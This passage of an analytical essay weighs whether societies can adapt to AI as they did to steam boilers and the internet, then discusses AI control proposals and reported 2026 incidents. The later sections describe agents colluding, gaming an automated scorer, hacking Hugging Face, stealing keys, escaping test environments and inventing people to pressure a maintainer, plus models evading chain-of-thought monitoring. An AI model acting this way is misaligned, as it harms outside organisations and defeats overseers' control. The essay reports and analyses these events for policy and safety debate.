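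This part of their argument bears most directly on the comparison with steam. Earlier machines replaced muscle or a narrow skill, so factory owners still needed workers. When workers went on strike, production stopped, which helped them win shorter hours and safer factories. An economy that no longer needed workers could ignore a strike. The harm would be irreversible because the change that caused it would also remove people's usual means of reversing it.

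### Whether people would push back

Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene. They propose measuring how many decisions AI makes in business and government, requiring human oversight of the critical ones, taxing the revenue that AI generates, and making democratic procedures faster and more representative. But they expect limits on AI to be stopgaps, because companies and countries give up some profit or power by obeying any limit and so have a reason to evade it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

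Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such accounts underestimate human resistance. He says both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that could slow or reverse the decline. In their scenarios, he writes, society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He finds this implausible because people who lose their jobs and influence form movements, elect different governments and fight back. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

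Jedlička adds that people respond to what they believe is coming as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Fear of advanced AI could likewise cause an upheaval, which he calls a *social singularity*, before any such AI exists. This makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, and he expects that the path of AI could branch, reverse or change abruptly. But a violent conflict over AI might leave people worse off than the slow decline would have.

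He is also somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss at length whether states, markets and culture could correct one another. They argue that people would become less able to resist as AI replaced them. Past successful protests can't settle the matter, because the protesters were always people the economy or the army needed. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the early stages, when people still do most of the work and can refuse to do it. But they may not see the need to act that early, since Christiano's scenario and the milder one from Kulveit and colleagues both begin with rising prosperity.

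Narayanan and Kapoor could challenge an earlier step in the argument. If they are right that more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI, companies and governments will still need people, and people will keep the influence this gives them. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to eliminate many of those jobs because AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for supervisors to follow. The number of people who can still say no to an AI system, and whose refusal has consequences, may therefore be a better measure of the danger than the unemployment rate.

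### Slowing down to keep learning

The remaining position is that people have to learn from AI systems as they build them, but the systems are now improving faster than people can learn. In September 2026, Pachocki gave the most detailed account of this position from inside an AI company. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

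His main reason concerns how researchers learn what a system is doing. OpenAI's reasoning models work through problems in words, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. During training, OpenAI rewards a model for its results and tries not to reward or penalise it for its reasoning. The model then has no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of its reasoning, so researchers can look for one there. This has been the company's main way of checking whether good behaviour in training continues outside it.

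Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and to other AI systems, and the company has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it, and they can do more without writing anything down. He hopes to improve the method and combine it with tools that examine the inside of the network directly. But if he is right about the trend, it weakens the case for iterative deployment, because developers will learn less about each new system than they did about the last.

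He considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He expects other people's AI systems to be able to break into most computer networks, and he thinks only powerful, aligned AI could protect those networks in real time. He also thinks little time is left to use the best available models to secure critical systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also want defenders to use AI, though they would not accept his forecast that AI will soon drive much of its own development.

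Pachocki proposes combining safety research with slower development where necessary. Safety standards that companies now set for themselves would become widely mandatory, and independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce them. A developer could build a more capable system only after gathering good enough evidence that the system would be safe. This would put the burden of proof on developers, as advocates of prohibition want, but at each step rather than once.

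Six days after Pachocki's essay, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". As the news agency ANI reported in September 2026, he proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but neither company could carry out the other two alone.

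By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their work in response to security incidents. Axios reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published the same month, Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

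These decisions support LeCun's expectation that developers will stop when they find a system unsafe. But the companies chose when to stop and will largely decide when to resume, and the first pauses came only after AI agents had attacked another company. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging, because the company acted on tests before release.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A company that slows down alone risks losing its lead to one that doesn't. In his essay, Pachocki doubts that speeding up AI research is the right choice for the research community as a whole, yet OpenAI directs its work towards recursive self-improvement because he believes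 there is no other way to stay at the frontier.

Even a slowdown that everyone joined would help only if researchers could use the time well. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and Pachocki says much the same about later progress. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, became possible only once models reasoned in words. If safety research generally depends on new models, a long pause could hold back the knowledge researchers were supposed to gain during it. A short pause avoids that problem but may end before researchers understand the systems they already have.

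## How societies learned from the failures of steam and the internet

In the early nineteenth century, engineers made steam engines much more powerful while knowing little about what happened inside a boiler, and thousands of people died before explosions became rare. Advocates of the adaptation view can fairly count the decline in explosions as a success, but in the United States it took about a century and depended on circumstances that may not hold for AI.

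### Why boilers burst

James Watt's engines used steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi). He opposed higher pressures because he thought boilers would explode. *High-Pressure, Part I* (2022) mentions a suspicion that he also wanted to protect his business from competitors, but accepts that the danger was real. After Watt's patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and cheaper to run.

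In her 1992 paper "High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software", reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), the computer scientist Nancy Leveson writes that engineers quickly learned how steam behaved in the cylinder but knew much less about how pressure built up in the boiler or how corrosion weakened it. Manufacturers fitted safety valves to release steam at a dangerous pressure and lead plugs designed to melt if the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept growing.

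The designers had misjudged the operators as well as the boiler. Few operators had proper training, and owners could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices. Bartrip reports in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (1980) that people often put bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure. One factory inspector knew of a twelve-year-old boy who had sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

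The first deadly explosion on an American steamboat killed several of the *Washington*'s crew in June 1816, according to *The Future Of An Explosion* in Invention & Technology. Leveson cites an official estimate that 233 explosions had killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097 by 1848.

People disagreed about why steam boilers exploded. Some thought the water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. Others thought that water pumped into an overheated boiler flashed into steam and burst it. In 1830, after an explosion at Memphis killed perhaps sixty people, the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society of mechanics and scientists, to investigate. Its members watched steam form in a glass boiler and blew up other boilers in an abandoned quarry. They disproved the hydrogen theory and found that adding water lowered the pressure. They also showed that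 a slow rise in pressure could be as deadly as a sudden one, which western steamboat men had not believed.

In 1836 the Institute sent Congress its findings on boiler explosions, but the people who ran the boats hardly heard of them. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) note in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* that the separate edition ran to only 500 copies. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from the study, which was by then over a decade old.

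### What the laws of 1838 and 1852 achieved

Congress first acted after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838 and killed at least 150 people. The Steamboat Act of that year required an inspection every six months but gave inspectors no criteria. Their only income was a five-dollar fee from the boat's owner, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent.

By 1852 the public had lost patience. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* attributes more than 700 deaths to seven explosions in the eight months before the new law. That count may be too high, since Langlois and colleagues' figures imply about 240 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852.

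The law the U.S. Congress passed in August 1852 was much stricter. Inspectors had to test each high-pressure boiler once a year by filling it with water and pumping it up to one and a half times its permitted working pressure. For a new boiler of standard size, the permitted pressure was 110 psi. Owners had to keep the boiler supplied with water even while the boat stood still. Inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's control, and a passenger boat that failed inspection could not get its papers. A panel in Philadelphia had recommended pressure tests and a locked valve in 1817, a year after the *Washington* exploded, but the state legislature ignored the advice, and Americans waited thirty-five years for these measures.

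The historian John G. Burke, in "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), argued that the country passed these laws reluctantly, after learning that owners' self-interest did not protect passengers. Langlois and colleagues tested this account by comparing explosions on the western rivers with the distance that passengers and crew travelled. The following averages of their yearly rates exclude 1838.

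| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–37, before the first Act | 35 | 272 |
| 1839–52, between the Acts | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–60, after the second Act | 2 | 28 |

Travel on these rivers grew about fifty-five-fold between 1825 and 1860, so newspapers could report more explosions even as each mile of travel became safer. The rate of explosions fell after 1838, but Langlois and colleagues found no effect from the first Act once they allowed for the improvement already under way. Mechanics had been making boilers safer on their own, for instance with pumps that kept feeding water while a boat was at the dock. The 1852 Act did make a difference. Over the next eight years, the rate of explosions averaged a little over a third of the rate projected from the earlier trend.

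This supports the adaptation view better than Burke's account does, because much of the learning came from people who made repairs without waiting for Congress. But the evidence is limited, because the paper is a first draft that leaves out fires and other accidents, and eight years is a short time to judge a law.

Supporters also overstated the reforms' success. A campaigner for the 1852 Act boasted in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that not one passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in the law's first seven months. The rates from Langlois and colleagues imply about ten deaths from explosions on the western rivers in 1853, including crew, which is still a large fall from 240. Some official remedies also disappointed. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) treats the Evans Patent Safety Guard, a controversial device that the Treasury introduced,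 as a failure of scientific technology.

### The rest of the century

The worst explosion came after the reforms. On 27 April 1865 the *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi near Memphis, killing more than 1,100 people. The law limited the boat to 376 people, but the men who loaded it ignored the limit and put more than 2,000 on board, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. A mechanic had hastily patched a leaking boiler a few days earlier. Design World explains that the overloaded boat swayed, so that water already too low in the boilers splashed against overheated metal.

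Congress had also left out the boilers in factories, sawmills and farms. Private insurers inspected some of these. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured and had a financial reason to find cracks early. A contributor to the online forum discussion *Steamboat Act of 1838 and 1852*, who had read about a century of the company's magazine, found that it published inspection statistics and accounts of explosions, which often referred to articles from years before.

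Insurers reached only the owners who wanted insurance. Between 1886 and 1896, cities and towns had 157 reported explosions and country districts had 1,985, though the country districts had far less steam power, according to an article on the Maritime History of the Great Lakes website. Legislators refused to require inspections because they thought the cost would fall on owners of the portable boilers used on farms and at oil wells. The article's writer complained that "those needing the inspection most opposed it most violently."

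In Britain, boiler explosions on land killed 209 people in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. Bartrip calculates that between about 1840 and 1869 deaths grew faster than the horsepower of the engines. Until the 1880s, explosions were investigated only if someone had died, and then only by a coroner's inquest. The jurors usually knew nothing about boilers and returned a verdict of accidental death, so nobody learned what to change. In 1882 Parliament gave the Board of Trade power to hold expert inquiries.

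By 1905 boiler explosions killed only 14 people a year in Britain but 383 in the United States, according to Leveson. American engineers could read the same science, so the gap probably came more from how well each country enforced its standards. In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state issued detailed boiler rules two years later. In 1915, 99 years after the explosion on the *Washington*, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a code for the whole country, which states and cities gradually adopted.

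### The internet's unfinished repair

The researchers who designed the internet wanted it to connect very different networks and to keep working when parts of it failed. Most of its early users trusted one another. In 1988 David Clark, one of its architects, published a list of the designers' goals, which did not include protection against malicious users. Any computer could send data to any other, and the recipient of an email had no reliable way to check who had sent it.

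On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. The Morris worm guessed weak passwords and used a debugging feature that many administrators had left switched on in their mail software. It also exploited a *buffer overflow* by sending a program more text than it had set aside room for, so that the excess overwrote neighbouring memory and made the computer run Morris's instructions. Each new copy checked whether the machine already had one, but Morris feared that administrators would fake the answer, so one time in seven the new copy ignored the answer. Copies accumulated until machines became unusable. The usual rough estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet.

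Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and circulated fixes within days. Distributing the fixes was harder, because the worm had slowed the network and some administrators had disconnected their machines to protect them. Later that month the US Defense Department's research agency funded a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, so that people who discovered a flaw would know where to report it and administrators would know where to find a fix.

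Researchers then argued for years about how widely to publicise a flaw. The manufacturer might do nothing if only it was told, but criminals could use a published flaw before a fix existed. Many researchers settled on telling the manufacturer first and publishing after a deadline. CERT allowed 45 days, and Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, later allowed 90. After damaging worms in 2001, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features, and in 2003 the company began to release fixes on a set day each month. Many phones and browsers now install fixes automatically.

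These practices have fixed many problems. The flaws that Morris used are long gone from ordinary computers, and browsers now encrypt most web traffic. But programmers keep making the same kinds of mistake. Microsoft said in 2019 that about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year came from errors in handling memory, which include the buffer overflow Morris used. And a fix protects only the people who install it. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm locked some 200,000 computers and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments, two months after Microsoft had fixed the flaw it used.

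Boiler explosions nearly disappeared, but much computer crime remains, and people tolerate it. Americans reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI. Banks refund some of the victims, companies buy insurance, and nearly everyone keeps using the internet because its benefits to them outweigh the losses.

### Who paid while society adapted

The people harmed while societies learned about boilers were seldom the people who profited from them. The *Washington*'s victims were crew, and most of those killed by boiler explosions in Britain were working-class. But far more people lost their livelihoods to industrialisation than were killed by it.

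The economic historian Robert Allen calculated in 2009 that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. He called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Between 1840 and 1900 wages rose by 123 per cent, faster than output. Allen argues that the new machines made capital scarce and profitable, and that wages caught up once owners had accumulated enough of it. Other historians, including Gregory Clark, estimate that wages rose sooner, so the length of the pause is still disputed.

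In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson put more weight on who held power. Factory owners chose machines that replaced skilled weavers and let them supervise cheaper workers, many of them children, more closely. Most workers could not vote, and the law banned their unions for a quarter of a century. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that wages improved when industries such as the railways created new kinds of work, and when workers gained enough political strength to claim a share of the gains. Society did adapt, but so slowly that a weaver born in 1780 could have lived to sixty and seen little of this improvement.

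In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk given that November, the education writer Audrey Watters (2026) made a related objection to calling AI normal. She thinks the word implies that technology moves inevitably towards progress, when people should be asking who has the power to direct it. She draws on the historian David Noble, whose *Forces of Production* examined how corporate and military interests shaped automation in post-war America. Noble argued that engineers are not neutral servants of progress, because they have to meet the criteria of those in power to practise their profession at all. Watters also disagrees with the irreversibility view, because she thinks its advocates vastly exaggerate what AI can do and ignore society's ability to respond. In her opinion, predictions of doom and of abundance both encourage people to surrender to a supposedly inevitable future, although they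 have a choice.

Watters admits that her reading may be ungenerous, and it is in one respect, because Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay rejects the idea that technology determines its own course and also warns about inequality. But her objection is a good one against anyone who cites steam as proof that new technologies turn out well. In 1830, steamboat owners told the Treasury's investigators that explosions were none of the government's business. They changed because mechanics, campaigners, inspectors and eventually Congress gave them safer equipment or made them use it. Watters's argument doesn't show whether people will be able to repair AI's failures, but it is a reason to doubt that they will do so without a political fight.

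### The conditions for learning from failure

The history of boilers suggests six conditions under which people can learn from a technology's failures:

1. Failures are local, so that most people remain unharmed and able to respond.
2. People can see that something has failed.
3. They can trace the failure to a cause.
4. The harm grows more slowly than people can repair it.
5. Society survives the failure.
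6. Whatever produces the failure does not adapt to the repair.

Steam met the fourth condition even though reform took decades, because each new boiler added to the danger but one explosion did not cause the next. It met the sixth because boilers did not start failing in new ways in response to inspection. The owners who put bricks on safety valves did adapt, which is why the 1852 Act let inspectors lock a valve away from the crew.

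| Condition | Steam boilers | The internet |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Yes | Partly: millions of machines can share one flaw |
| Visible | Yes | Partly: worms are obvious, but spies can go unnoticed for months |
| Traceable | Only after experiments and expert inquiries | Usually for the flaw, often not for the attacker |
| Slower than the repair | Yes | Not always |
| Survivable | Yes | Yes, so far |
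| Does not adapt | Yes, apart from owners who evaded the rules | No: attackers look for whatever the last repair missed |

The Slammer worm shows how badly the internet can fail the fourth condition. In January 2003 it infected about 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, too quickly for anyone to write a patch. Microsoft had released one six months earlier, and it protected the computers on which administrators had installed it.

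People still learned from the internet's failures, so some of the conditions are evidently not essential. When attackers adapt, defenders never finish the repair, but they can keep up as long as each attack leaves them able to respond. This is the fifth condition, and the only one they cannot do without. Many attackers don't threaten it, because a thief who steals through online banking needs online banking to work.

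People can also create some of the conditions deliberately. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when share prices collapsed within minutes and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators then introduced new circuit breakers, which pause trading and give people time to find out what is wrong. Software engineers sometimes remove such safeguards. Leveson describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose designers replaced the usual hardware safety locks with software. Several patients received massive overdoses, and the company finally put hardware protection back. Leveson thought the history of steam held many lessons for software, but she noted as an important difference that computers were beginning to control systems capable of large-scale destruction, where "even a few accidents may be disastrous."

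### Bombs, germs and gases

Those who doubt the comparison with steam can point to nuclear weapons, a less comforting precedent, because a large nuclear war would fail the first condition and might fail the fifth. Governments have nonetheless learned from nuclear accidents and false alarms. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two hydrogen bombs, neither of which produced a nuclear explosion. In November 1979 a training program made American warning computers display a Soviet attack that was not happening. Engineers improved the locks on the weapons over the years, and Washington and Moscow set up a direct line after the Cuban missile crisis.

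People can therefore study near misses to learn something about a failure too catastrophic to allow, but this doesn't show them how much of their survival they owe to luck. The world has gone more than eighty years without a nuclear war, as we would expect if the safeguards were excellent, but this could also have happened with poor ones.

People compare AI with nuclear weapons because of the worst failure they could cause, while economists compare it with electricity because of its economic reach. Both comparisons could be right about those properties, but bombs are a poor guide to how firms will adopt AI, as electricity is to how badly AI could fail.

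Engineered pathogens make the first condition harder to judge, because a germ can turn a local accident into a global one. In 1978 a medical photographer died of smallpox that almost certainly came from a laboratory in her building at the University of Birmingham in England. Doctors traced, isolated and vaccinated her contacts, and the outbreak ended. An influenza strain that had disappeared in the 1950s returned in 1977 and spread around the world. It was so similar to old samples that many virologists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Neither virus was engineered, but how far each one spread depended on how contagious it was and whether doctors could stop it.

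Biologists took precautions with engineered organisms before any disaster occurred. In 1974 they suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and the next year, at a conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed to use stricter containment for experiments they judged riskier. Most of the work resumed and proved safe. "Biotechnology" is too broad a category to predict how an experiment will fail, because it covers both harmless laboratory bacteria and a virus that could start a pandemic. "AI" may be too broad in the same way. The sixth condition can also fail without intelligence, as it does when germs evolve resistance to drugs.

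Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, did not meet several of the conditions, but people have still largely repaired the damage. The harm was global and invisible. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which led to a ban on CFCs. The gases persist for so long that scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone to recover fully until about 2066. This success depended on researchers knowing from theory what to look for, and on CFCs having few manufacturers, who were able to make substitutes.

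Greenhouse gases have been much harder to deal with. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide increased, and in 1992 governments signed a convention to limit the danger. Yearly emissions have grown considerably since. People have long known the cause, but almost every part of the economy came to depend on fossil fuels before they tried to cut emissions.

Climate change is also part of the history of steam, because steam engines burned coal. When engineers published the ASME code in 1915, they could reasonably have thought they were close to solving the main danger of steam. Hardly anyone then saw coal smoke as a threat to the climate. Boiler explosions support the adaptation view, but Kasirzadeh compares emissions, including the carbon dioxide that steam engines produced, with slow, irreversible failures. Someone who agrees that AI is like steam therefore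 still has to say which of steam's failures AI's failures will resemble.

Historical precedents are also a biased sample, because only survivors can record history. The record could not include a technology that killed everyone, however likely such a technology was. The claim that people have always adapted would therefore be true wherever people survived. This doesn't make extinction likely, but it makes a long run of survival weaker evidence than it seems.

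Comparing an AI system to an earlier technology is useful when the two share the properties that determined how the earlier technology's failures turned out. AI systems differ from one another in those properties. The failure of Epic's sepsis tool in hospitals may well have met all six conditions, but an AI agent that searches for weaknesses in a network fails the sixth, just as a human attacker does. Whether a more capable system could also fail the fifth depends on what it can do and what power people give it, which we can't learn from the history of boilers or bombs.

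## Whether advanced AI stays under control as a tool

People made steam safer by restraining the owners and operators of engines, since the engines themselves did not try to get round safety devices. If AI remains a tool, people can make it safer in much the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in April 2025 that AI is "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and that keeping control would not require drastic policies. Since then AI agents have come into everyday use, and in the summer of 2026 some of them attacked outside organisations although nobody had told them to.

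### Proposals for AI that advises without acting

*Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky's 2012 proposal to build AI as a tool rather than an agent, quotes his definitions of the two. Both kinds first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a set of data. A tool AI then tells a person what that action is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions would also score well, whereas an agent AI carries out the action. Karnofsky's main example of a tool, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he could, but it only shows them to the driver, who can ignore them.

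The reply gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI finds two plans that would work, killing everyone and curing every disease. An agent might carry out the first, whereas a tool would present both and let a person choose.

Yudkowsky, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, doubted that people could judge other plans as easily as a driving route. A driver can see how long a route is, but a plan for reforming an economy has too many consequences for anyone to read a full list, so the machine would have to select the ones worth mentioning. To select well, it would need an accurate model of what people care about, and giving it one is a large part of the alignment problem that tool AI was supposed to avoid. His argument shows that a tool could badly mislead its user, but not that tools are as dangerous as agents, because a person who distrusts a plan can still refuse to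 carry it out.

Both men turned out to be partly right. The first popular chatbots mostly wrote text for people to read, and people found this very useful. But programmers soon ran the same models as agents, so building a tool did not determine how people would use it. Anyone who accepts thousands of lines of code from a chatbot without reading them also has the problem Yudkowsky described, even if the chatbot never acts.

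Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that economic pressure would turn tools into agents, because companies that insisted on tools would lose business to companies that used agents. An agent that trades shares, for example, is faster and cheaper than a tool because it doesn't wait for a person to approve each trade. Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to study and which experiments to run learns more from the same resources.

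This prediction has held up well. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that during 2025, agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex became able to automate programming tasks that take hours. But pressure to use agents is not the same as pressure to give them unlimited access. A bank can let an agent prepare payments and still require a clerk to release them. Gwern's argument implies that the clerk slows the bank down and costs it money, which is a reason to expect some banks to remove that step.

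Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether superhuman AI had to be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might design a protein and another might test the design. Others would develop new services, so AI could speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself. Drexler accepted that people might still build dangerous agents. He thought people could keep services from colluding, for instance by giving them different designs and training and restricting what passed between them.

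OpenAI's test in July 2026 was a little like Drexler's arrangement. It involved a great many agents with separate tasks, and the company meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated anyway and worked on a common project, so bounded tasks were not enough to keep the agents' behaviour within bounds. But many of the agents were copies of the same model, so they lacked the variety Drexler relied on. The incident is better evidence that companies neglect his precautions than that the precautions fail.

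*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and his co-authors, proposes a "Scientist AI" deliberately designed without agency or goals to pursue in the world. One part would produce theories that could explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is. The system could also act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the probability that an action would cause harm before the agent took it. The surrounding software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit.

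The spread of agents has made the guardrail the more relevant half of this proposal, since a company could adopt it without giving up its agents. But in July much of the danger came from how hundreds of agents used one another's results, so a guardrail would need to predict the whole group's behaviour, not just one agent's next step. Checking every step also takes time, and Gwern's argument applies to that delay too.

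### What the agents did in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a test of how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

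On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and by mistake gave some of them impossible tasks. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They mainly tried to make the automated scorer pass them on tasks they could not do. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, and the investigators think they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

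Words such as "wanted" and "believed" here refer to what the agents wrote in their reasoning and what they then did. The investigators found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack still joined in. In their reasoning, they mentioned the value of the research to the group and an inclination to help their "peers". Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result.

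The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and moved through its internal systems. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported that the agents also got into a group of OpenAI's own computers and obtained secret keys, which exposed some internal data to the public internet. Nobody realised what the agents were doing for two months. OpenAI restricted the outside investigation to the week of the attack, so the fullest independent account leaves out most of that period.

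The Indian Express reports that Anthropic and Meta have also had rogue agents, on a smaller scale than OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR says that Anthropic's agents escaped from their test environments to cheat on tasks.

*Incident Report* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the most detailed account of test conditions. It covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but he refused.

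AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse. It had also worded some tasks wrongly, so the agents concluded there was no permitted solution. Nobody had told the agents to stay off outside systems. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and in 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. We can't take these as rates for ordinary use, because the public versions of such models have their filters on and the runs were not independent. Later agents found and used instructions that an earlier one had left for them. AISI also couldn't establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people and when they thought the situation was part of the test.

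### An alignment failure or a security failure

Many AI safety researchers see a warning about alignment in these events. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, the July attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says the attack followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would. He thinks it differed mainly in that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. He blames training methods that produce models bent on high scores, and says that penalising cheating sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly.

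OpenAI's agents also cheated in tests unrelated to cybersecurity, including one with a protein database and one with a spreadsheet. This leads Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities and motives of AI agents, to suspect that the cheating has deeper causes, according to Newsbeast's Greek news report *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*.

Security practitioners mostly blame the companies' carelessness, as do many software engineers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) said that in the British case AISI "accidentally attacked other companies" with the safety filters off. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents at Hugging Face acted of their own volition. Its two writers, who say they have no special knowledge of AI, add that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

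AISI's own findings partly support the charge of carelessness. It admits it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The agents' activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July through a general security alert. Its staff contained it within about an hour of the discovery.

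Carelessness explains how the agents reached outside systems, but not why they attacked anyone once they could. Impossible tasks don't fully explain the attacks either, because AISI found runs in which the agent went beyond its task even though it had the instructions to finish properly. But a tendency to cheat doesn't explain why nobody at OpenAI noticed for so long. The harm required both an agent that ignored the limits of its task and barriers too weak to stop it, so we can't settle which explanation is right by asking which failure caused the harm.

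Safety engineers are used to accidents of this sort. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies STAMP, an accident-analysis method developed by Leveson, the computer scientist who compared software with steam engines. STAMP treats machines and the organisation around them as one structure, in which people give instructions, receive information and make corrections. In this method, an accident means the structure has lost control of something. An investigator using it would ask what OpenAI's training had encouraged, what information reached the staff supervising the test, and who had the authority to stop it.

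### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle reading

Kapoor and Narayanan (September 2026) tried to combine the two explanations in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They agree with security practitioners that OpenAI did not protect its systems adequately and that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they don't think thirty-year-old security methods are enough for AI agents. They say that people will be able to control increasingly capable agents only by investing enough in better methods.

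They want legislators to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also call for more research on control, practical tools based on what researchers already know, and changes inside companies to ensure that engineers use those tools. They expect extra spending on control to achieve more than extra spending on alignment, because the incidents showed that companies were neglecting available techniques. That argument is good for the next few years but weaker for later systems, because the easy gains will be gone once companies have adopted those techniques.

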